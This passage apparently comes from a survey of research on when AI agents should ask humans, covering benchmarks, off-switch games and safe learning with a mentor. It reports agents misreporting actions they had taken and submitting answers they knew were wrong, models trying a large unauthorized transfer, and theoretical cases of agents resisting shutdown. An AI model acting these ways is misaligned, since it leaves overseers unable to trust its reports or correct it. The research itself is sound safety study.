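So in at least 90% of new cases, the options the robot keeps include the right one. If the person always picks the right option when it is there, the robot chooses the right plan at least 90% of the time. These rates are averages over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, the rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that their target would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

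The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the decisions the robot makes alone. Suppose it faces 1,000 tasks, asks about 600, and gets the right plan in 900. All 100 failures could be among the 400 tasks where it didn't ask, which would make it right only 75% of the time on its own. As with calibration, a system can also have a good overall figure but fail often on one kind of case, such as the tables that yearly jobs use.

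Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several simpler methods on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks and bowls under ambiguous instructions. With a success target of 85%, KnowNo came closest to the target overall. One alternative had the model say whether it was certain, and another had it list the plausible options itself. Neither gave the user any way to set the error rate. On a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials. A method that used the model's probabilities without calibration needed help in 81% to reach the same rate of correct plans, 87%. Without any help, 62% of the plans were correct. (The robot completed only 76% of the tasks with KnowNo, since it can still drop the right bowl.)

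These results came from Google's PaLM 2. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, which oddly favoured options D and E. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, so its poor confidence scores led to more questions rather than more failures.

#### When conditions shift

The argument about ranks fails if new cases differ from the old ones. A company might calibrate its agent on tables that people checked in spring and then use it in January, or calibrate it on marketing data and then use it on billing data. The 90% figure is then unsupported, and the agent gets no warning of this.

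Each step a robot takes also affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by treating a whole task as one case. They scored each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, and used these scores to set one threshold for every step. This protects the whole sequence only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks.

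Statisticians have two main remedies for changes in the source itself. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, which requires a good estimate of how the mix of cases has changed. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error level after every case. With a 10% target, for example, it might lower the level by 0.9 points whenever the right option was missing from the agent's list and raise it by 0.1 points whenever it was there. These adjustments cancel out when one case in ten goes wrong, so the long-run error rate settles near 10% even if conditions keep changing. However, the method can do badly for a while after a sudden change, and the agent has to find out each time whether the right option was on its list. If it deletes a table without asking, it may not find out for months whether that was the right choice.

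### Noticing that something is missing

Conformal prediction starts from the options a model has generated. An agent that doesn't know it lacks a fact may consider only one option and be very confident in it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when they lack a fact.

The researchers took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from existing tests and hid three to five pieces of essential information in each. Of these 1,131 gaps, which they call blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop has to be. The missing details are too specific to guess, and the researchers kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without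 asking. The agent could put questions to another language model playing a human, which gave the missing information if a question targeted a blocker and otherwise replied only that the question was irrelevant.

Most of the blockers appear only once the work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers when it could read the database question but not look at the database, and 61% when it could do both. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs to know.

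Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that it asks about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

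The main results are below. A task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
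| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

Among the other models tested, GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%. An agent needs to find all of a task's blockers to solve it. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each blocker, it would find all four in a typical database question in 14% of attempts.

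The GPT models in the table mostly formed a wrong belief early and worked from it, so they seldom saw any reason to ask. In one case, GPT-5.4 looked for places with stable economic conditions using a column called "economic_resilience", which did not exist according to the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem but did not act on it. Among its database failures, 20 involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In 8 of these, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked.

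Ask-F1 has a weakness as a target for designers because it doesn't account for what a question or a mistake costs. Suppose one agent asks 12 questions and finds all five blockers, while another asks three questions and finds three of them. Their Ask-F1 scores are 59% and 75%, but only the first agent can solve the task. If a question costs $10 and a wrong result costs $5,000, the first agent is clearly better.

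#### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found.

These numbers imply a rule for when to ask. In a task with four blockers, finding one more is worth 0.3 points plus 0.25 from the bonus, or 0.55 in total. If the chance that a question finds a new blocker is *p*, asking raises the expected score when 0.55*p* is greater than 0.1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 15%. Tripling the penalty to 0.3 would raise this threshold to about 35%, so a company could adjust the reward to match what its reviewers' time is worth.

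After training on 120 tasks in one field, the model had better precision and recall and solved more tasks when tested on 30 new tasks from the same field. Training on database questions also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But each of the 30 test tasks is worth more than three percentage points, so the size of any gain is uncertain. Every task also had at least three blockers, so the model had no practice with tasks where it should have asked nothing.

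### Stopping in time

Testing whether an agent knows when to stop requires tasks where it should go ahead as well as tasks where it should not. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of such tasks. In each pair, one version is ready to carry out, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a record that contradicts the request. The agent should then refuse or ask for clarification. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. An agent that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

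The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5%, with an average of 45.7%. They handled 80.6% of the ready tasks correctly but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 practically tied for first place. Gemini did better on the ready tasks (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Claude), while Claude did better on the others (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). Models that were good at the tasks were no better at stopping when they should, and most models were slightly less likely to stop on the altered version of a task when they had solved the ready one.

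Models' accuracy varied widely with the reason for stopping. On average, they got 61% of pairs right when they lacked a suitable tool or a tool failed, 46% when the action could have dangerous consequences, 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% when the user's own constraints contradicted each other. A failed tool usually produces an error message, whereas an agent has to compare two statements to see that they conflict. But when the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of the agents that failed had already received it from a tool and carried on.

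The models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They refused or asked in 63.0% of the altered tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0% of those that called only for a report. In one task where they should have stopped, three models tried to send a simulated bank transfer of $5,000,000, which failed only because the account didn't have enough money. These results are another reason to enforce approval outside the model.

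In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent carried out the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models noticed that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after cancelling a flight, when it was too late for a question to help.

A language model generated all the tasks, and each model attempted each task once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed, so bad tasks probably explain little of the failure rate.

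### Asking about the facts that matter

An agent may notice several gaps in its information but have time to ask about only a few. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can tell which missing facts would change their decisions. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A simulated operator knows facts that the records lack but answers only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

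The researchers used planning problems because a computer can calculate exactly what each fact is worth. They give every plan a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that cannot be carried out or is at least twice as costly as the best. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds has to choose one plan for both possibilities. The value of the fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

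value = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

A question has no value if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In one task, a sweet maker has to choose a recipe. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so there is no point in asking. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about. A question's value also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about planning rides, a limit of 25 minutes per ride makes no difference by itself but matters once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

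Many of the facts that change the best plan are paired with a similar fact that doesn't. In the ride-planning task, the best plan changes because vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds of fact equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should learn more of the facts that matter.

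| Model | Questions per task | Learned facts that change the plan | Learned look-alikes | First plan could not be carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the look-alikes. This small preference for the facts that mattered is uncertain because each model attempted the 43 tasks only once, and it disappeared on the 17 tasks in the main group of large problems. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task in that group and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes. The models could plan well enough when they had all the information from the start, as only 5–28% of their plans then could not be carried out.

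Tang and colleagues suggest that the program that scores the plans could also rank the questions. A scheduling agent could work out the best plan if vehicle 1 returns at 10:00 and the best plan if it returns at 11:40, and ask only if the two plans differ. But the agent first has to think of asking about vehicle 1, and the calculation doesn't help with that.

After a rejection, the agents could revise their plans twice, and all of them improved. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything but still cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62, because a rejection itself shows that something is wrong. The final result can therefore make an agent look better at asking than it is, and after a real deletion, an agent would get no second attempt.

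Real people are also less forthcoming than most simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The team adjusted the simulated operator in the main test to behave more like these people. In HiL-Bench, a well-aimed question always gets a complete answer, which probably makes asking look easier than it is.

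### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's study of about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, most of them software work, gives some idea of how often an agent asks in ordinary use. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but interruptions rose more slowly than questions. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

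Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In 21% of cases it needed diagnostic information or test results, in 13% it wanted to clarify a vague request, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it sought approval. Only some of these stops are requests for a second opinion.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random moments would ask more questions on them. If 10 turns in 100 call for a question and an agent asks in 16 turns picked at random, it will ask in only one or two of those 10 on average.

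Users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, so comparing questions with interruptions doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%, although new users more often approved each action beforehand. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude probably should have asked in some of those cases.

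HiL-Bench, which checks each question against a known gap, shows that a model can ask often without most of its questions being useful. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5, but 26% of Claude's questions were useful, compared with 57% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. Claude still found more of the gaps. To judge Claude's questions in real sessions, Anthropic would need to know whether each answer changed what Claude did next. Somebody would also have to check a sample of the turns in which Claude didn't ask.

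## Giving the agent a reason to ask

An agent can notice that a decision is risky and still have no reason to ask. Suppose a coding agent's only reward is one point for each task it finishes. If there is a 20% chance that the database's owner would refuse a change the task needs, asking her first lowers the agent's expected score from 1 to 0.8. Her reasons for refusing make no difference, because the score doesn't depend on what she wants.

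Scoring the agent on whether its answer is right gives it a better reason to ask, but it may not learn to ask in training. An agent that never asks never gets a reply, so its score can't show that a reply would have helped. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as a request for an amount that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019. The models never asked a clarifying question, even after fine-tuning on sample conversations that included them.

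The researchers then directly rewarded asking. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and lost 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. It also earned points when the user's reply made the right answer more likely. After this training, the larger model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the 0.3-point bonus and penalties, it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous ones. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so most of the model's queries would still be unnecessary. In 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones.

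### The off-switch game

Giving an agent a bonus for asking requires somebody to label the cases where it should ask. An agent that tries to do what its owner wants, but isn't sure what that is, can have a reason to ask without any labels.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Waiting is a request for approval that the robot can choose not to make.

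Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot wants to maximise this value but doesn't know it. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average over everything the robot considers possible, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who judges perfectly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

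E[max(*U*, 0)].

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is never less than the value of acting or of stopping. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

For example, an agent is considering renaming the columns of a table in a consistent style. There is an 80% chance that the owner would like this, which would be worth $10 to her, and a 20% chance that she would dislike it and lose $30 undoing it:

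| | She would like it (80%) | She would dislike it (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename without asking | $10 | −$30 | $2 |
| Leave the columns alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask first | $10 | $0 | $8 |

Asking is worth $6 more than acting because it avoids a 20% chance of losing $30.

The agent has to treat the owner's answer as evidence about what she wants. An agent that stored only the average value of $2 and never revised it would count every refusal as a loss of $2. The answer also has to depend on her preferences. If she approved or refused by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only $1.

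An agent that is certain she would like the change gains nothing by asking. Acting and asking are both worth $10 if she judges perfectly, and any fee or chance that she misjudges makes asking worth less. Such an agent may have a reason to disable its off switch, since a mistaken shutdown would prevent it from doing something it is sure is good.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not she would like the change. Asking is then worth

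0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*.

This is more than the $2 from acting alone only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If she is wrong 10% of the time, asking is still worth $6.60. When a query costs *c* dollars, the limit on *e* falls to (6 − *c*)/14. It also falls as the agent becomes surer that she would like the change:

| Chance that she would like it | Value of acting alone | Highest useful error rate, free query | $1 query | $3 query |
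|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| 95% | $8.00 | 14% | 5% | not worth asking |
| 99% | $9.60 | 3% | not worth asking | not worth asking |

As with the basic cost rule, an overconfident agent stops asking too soon.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler pressing an off switch would be almost no evidence about the driving, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

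A person may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of the game, the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = $10, the owner would refuse 27% of the renamings she would like but allow only 5% of those she would dislike. Her overall error rate is 22%, and asking is worth about $5.56. If she made mistakes at that rate in both cases, asking would be worth only $4.86.

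There is also a general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the better of acting and stopping is

Δ = σ²*s* − |μ|*k*.

Here *s* is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, when *U* rises by one unit, and *k* is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. If she answers at random, *s* is zero and asking can't help, however unsure the robot is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

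Making an agent more uncertain gives it a stronger reason to ask, but can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness most when it had many actions to choose from. An agent with no idea what its owner wants doesn't know which action to propose.

### Should the agent always obey?

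Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that even when the owner knows what she wants, an agent that always obeys her wastes what it could learn about her. In their model, a person orders an action at every step, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. Each action has features, such as its cost and speed, and only the person knows how much each feature matters to her. The robot estimates this from her orders.

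"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model that makes the best use of a person's past orders never does worse on average than one that follows every order. It does better if she sometimes orders the wrong thing. Suppose an owner has told an agent to keep customer tables 49 times, and then orders it to delete one late on a Friday. An obedient agent deletes the table, while one that has learned her preferences can recognise a likely slip. A robot has to disobey sometimes to gain this advantage, because one that follows every order can do no better than the person giving them. The advantage is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to learn from her.

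This argument fails if the robot has the wrong model of what she cares about. In simulations with ten features, a robot whose model left some of them out disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, if an agent's model covers storage costs and speed but not tax records, an owner's repeated orders to keep old tables will look like mistakes. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer. The robot then obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed.

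Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of human preferences is missing features. Under one standard way of estimating preferences, a robot with a correct model should agree with almost any single order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model fails too often, the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

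Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that a designer can foresee every such error. In his example, an action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the harmful outcome at +54. The robot is still unsure which outcome it faces, but uncertainty protects the person only if the robot considers the truth possible. Here it considers both outcomes better than the safe alternative, so it ignores an order to shut down. This happens with a harmful action in 5% of all cases, and the resulting average loss of 2.5 is more than the robot could ever gain.

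The result improves if the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe alternative followed by a shutdown, which earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the situation where the command works. Carey recommends looking for designs where shutdown depends on one small module that people can verify, rather than on the robot's whole model of human preferences. For a database agent, that module could be the confirmation step that blocks deletions even when the agent's model of its owner is wrong.

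The off-switch result also depends on what each side knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another way to learn her preferences, it might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide. Private information can also lead an agent that shares the person's goals to resist shutdown. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) attribute this result to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). For example, an agent may have read a file that its owner hasn't seen, and expect her to refuse a change that the file shows to be harmless.

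*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the robot must already be trying to do what the person wants, and getting an AI system to do that is an open problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks the agent's goals in strict order of priority, so that the agent defers whether or not it is unsure of anyone's preferences.

### The Oversight Game

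Overman and Bayati also do without uncertainty about preferences. They take an existing agent, leave it unchanged, and add a policy that decides at each step whether it should "play", which means carrying out its next action, or "ask". At the same moment, the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee":

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
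| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can allow the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can't stop an agent that acts without asking, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. The off-switch game is the special case of this game with one decision, where the person always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the agent down.

#### When more autonomy does no harm

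Overman and Bayati give a condition under which the agent can ask less without making the person worse off. It relies on a Markov potential game. In a Markov game, the players' choices at each step earn them rewards and affect the situation at the next step. A player's value, *V*, is the expected total of these rewards, with later ones counting for less. The game is a potential game if a single function Φ tracks the gains of every player. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't,

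*V*(new) − *V*(old) = Φ(new) − Φ(old),

where *V* is the value to the player who changed.

The person's value is then Φ plus an extra term that depends only on the agent's policy. The theorem requires that this term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing at a step, which means the person must not benefit merely from being asked. Under this condition, if the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the person worse off either.

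If the agent gains 2 by playing instead of asking, Φ also rises by 2. The person then gains at least 2, provided the extra term in her payoff doesn't fall. But if she learns about her database from the agent's questions, and losing them lowers that term by 5, she ends up 3 worse off even though the agent has gained.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits the agent benefits the person equally. The hard part is making the reward match what the person cares about, since somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation.

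Small differences between the agent's and the person's rewards can add up over many steps. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, an agent that gains by asking less can reduce the person's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in one of the experiments was 50, so a guarantee this loose would offer little protection.

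#### The experiments

In that experiment, the researchers placed lava on an agent's usual route through a simulated grid. The overseer was also a program, and it could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava, and both players intervened at about 28% of steps. In another version, each player received only its own penalties, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps, while the overseer checked at only 32%.

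The main experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a safety test for agents that use tools. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to unlock the door for everyone invited to a party from 8 pm. The agent could admit the wrong guests, or give guests permanent access because the user gave no end time. Each mistake loses 40 points, and each check loses 6, half for asking and half for overseeing. Never asking scores an average of −32, and asking at every step scores about −18. Overman and Bayati report a score of about +21 for asking only at the two risky steps. This seems too high, since deducting 6 points for each check gives between 10.5 and 12.6, but selective asking is still clearly best.

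Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the person, and learned separately from the shared reward. After training, the agent asked at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, averaged over ten runs, though the rate at safe steps ranged from 0% to 19%. Before training, the agent already asked at about 85% of risky steps, probably because its instructions were to ask about ambiguous or risky actions. It also asked at 40–50% of safe steps, so training mainly reduced unnecessary questions.

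The right choice was fairly easy to learn in these scenarios because skipping a check at a risky step lost the agent at least 12.6 points in expectation, more than twice the deduction for checking. A check also always prevented the violation, which no human reviewer can guarantee. The overseer was a language model trained on the same reward as the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would learn to work this well with a real person, who may get tired or care about something the reward leaves out.

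## How often to ask when mistakes cannot be undone

In the Oversight Game experiment, the agent learned when to ask by making mistakes, and it could always move on to another scenario. On a live system, an agent may not get another chance after a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting records, sending messages and committing payments as actions that an agent may be unable to reverse, and notes that taking such an action early in a task also limits what the agent can correct later.

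Small risks add up over many steps. If every step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the company's data, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a loss is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

To keep the total risk over those steps to 1%, the agent must reduce the average risk per step to about one in a million. It can't learn to do this by trial and error, because even one loss would be unacceptable.

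In learning theory, a program usually meets the standard if its average loss per step approaches that of a good reference policy. A program that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets this standard, since its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. This standard makes sense if the program can recover from every mistake or start again, but if a mistake is final, the program fails the first time it makes one. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls situations that a program can't recover from "traps", and notes that no program can be sure of avoiding them in every environment. An action that the program has never tried might be the best one available or lead to a trap, and the program can't find out which without trying it.

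### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask a mentor, a reviewer who shows what they would do in the current situation. At each step *t*, the agent sees a situation *x* and either chooses an action *y* or asks the mentor, whose action then goes ahead. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a single medical error.

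The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of its payoffs. If the payoffs are 0.999, 1 and 0.99, that chance is 98.9%. A single payoff of zero makes the product zero, whatever the agent does at the other steps. In the usual model, by contrast, the agent tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs, so a good step can make up for a bad one.

The agent never sees the payoffs. If it deletes a table and nobody complains, it can't tell whether the risk was zero or 1%. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it gets information only about the cases it sends for review, which is an extreme case of selective feedback.

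Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done in the same situations. If *m* is the mentor's action at each step, regret is

∏ μ(*x*, *m*) − ∏ μ(*x*, *y*),

where each product runs over all *T* steps. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99.9% and the agent does so with probability 98.9%, the regret is one percentage point.

Plaut and colleagues want the agent to have subconstant regret, which means that its total regret over the whole run approaches zero as *T* grows. They also want it to make a sublinear number of queries, so that the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero too. The mentor may still have to answer more questions in a longer run. For example, an agent that makes *T*^0.75 queries (an exponent chosen only for illustration) asks 1,000 times in 10,000 steps, or 10% of the time, and a million times in 100 million steps,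 or 1% of the time.

Total risk can shrink as a run gets longer because the agent is given the run's length, *T*, in advance and sets its level of caution accordingly. An agent set to run for 100 million steps is more careful from the first step than one set to run for 10,000.

#### Using old answers in new situations

The agent can ask less over time only if the mentor's answer in one situation is some guide to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor did in an earlier situation *x*′. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from what the mentor's own choice in *x* would give by at most

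*G* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *G* is a fixed number. If *G* is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, copying the old answer adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

Without some assumption like this, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to predict the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't do this with few queries, even under the other assumptions of their main theorem.

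### When asking less leads to disaster

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries is sublinear and the mentor may follow any policy that satisfies the assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes one. This holds even if the agent knows *G* and the full list of situations in advance.

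The proof represents each situation as a single number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, which the mentor knows, and learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. There are more sections than queries, so the agent has to guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

A wrong guess is riskiest in the middle of a section, and local generalization reduces this risk as the sections get narrower. With as many sections as steps and *G* = 1, an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least about a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses fewer sections than steps, but still more sections than queries.

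Suppose *G* is 1 and the agent makes *T*^0.75 queries. In 100 million steps, it makes a million queries. If the proof uses 10 million sections, at most a tenth of them contain a query, and the agent's chance of survival is about one in three. In 10^16 steps with 10^14 sections, that chance falls to about 4 in a million. The mentor's chance of survival is 100% in both cases.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

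The proof relies on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result when the agent knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. For example, the agent might know that the mentor archives any table that has gone unused for a certain number of days, but not know the number.

With two possible actions, their algorithm works as follows:

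1. Make a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates the whole class, and give each candidate the same weight.
2. At each step, query the mentor with a small fixed probability. After the answer, reduce the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. If there was no such query, pick a candidate at random, with a higher chance for those with more weight, and see what action it proposes.
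4. Among the unfamiliar cases from earlier queries, find the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is further away than a set limit, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The check in step 4 depends on the action as well as the situation. Seeing the mentor keep fifty similar tables doesn't allow the agent to archive the next one. To do that, it needs a nearby case in which the mentor archived a table.

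#### The guarantee

The algorithm achieves subconstant regret and sublinear queries if the class of policies is simple enough, in either of two senses standard in learning theory. One is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best possible learner to make by choosing the hardest cases.

The other requires a finite VC dimension, and limits how precisely an opponent can choose the cases. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the archiving rule. With two tables, no choice of cut-off archives the one that somebody used recently and keeps the one that nobody has touched for years. (The Littlestone dimension of such rules is infinite if the cut-off can be any number in a range, which is why the second version is useful.)

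Let *n* be the number of measurements that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues prove that

- regret shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)), and
- the number of queries grows no faster than *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)).

With one measurement, these are *T*^(−1/3) and *T*^(5/6). In a million steps, that would mean a regret of about 1% and 100,000 queries.

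The proof separately limits the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. In the example with a million steps, the random queries in step 2 happen 10% of the time. The agent learns enough from them about the mentor's policy to differ from the mentor in only about 100 steps. Each time it differs, the check in step 4 ensures that the mentor took the same action in a case no more than 0.0001 away, so the mistake adds a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. A hundred mistakes therefore add at most about 1% in total.

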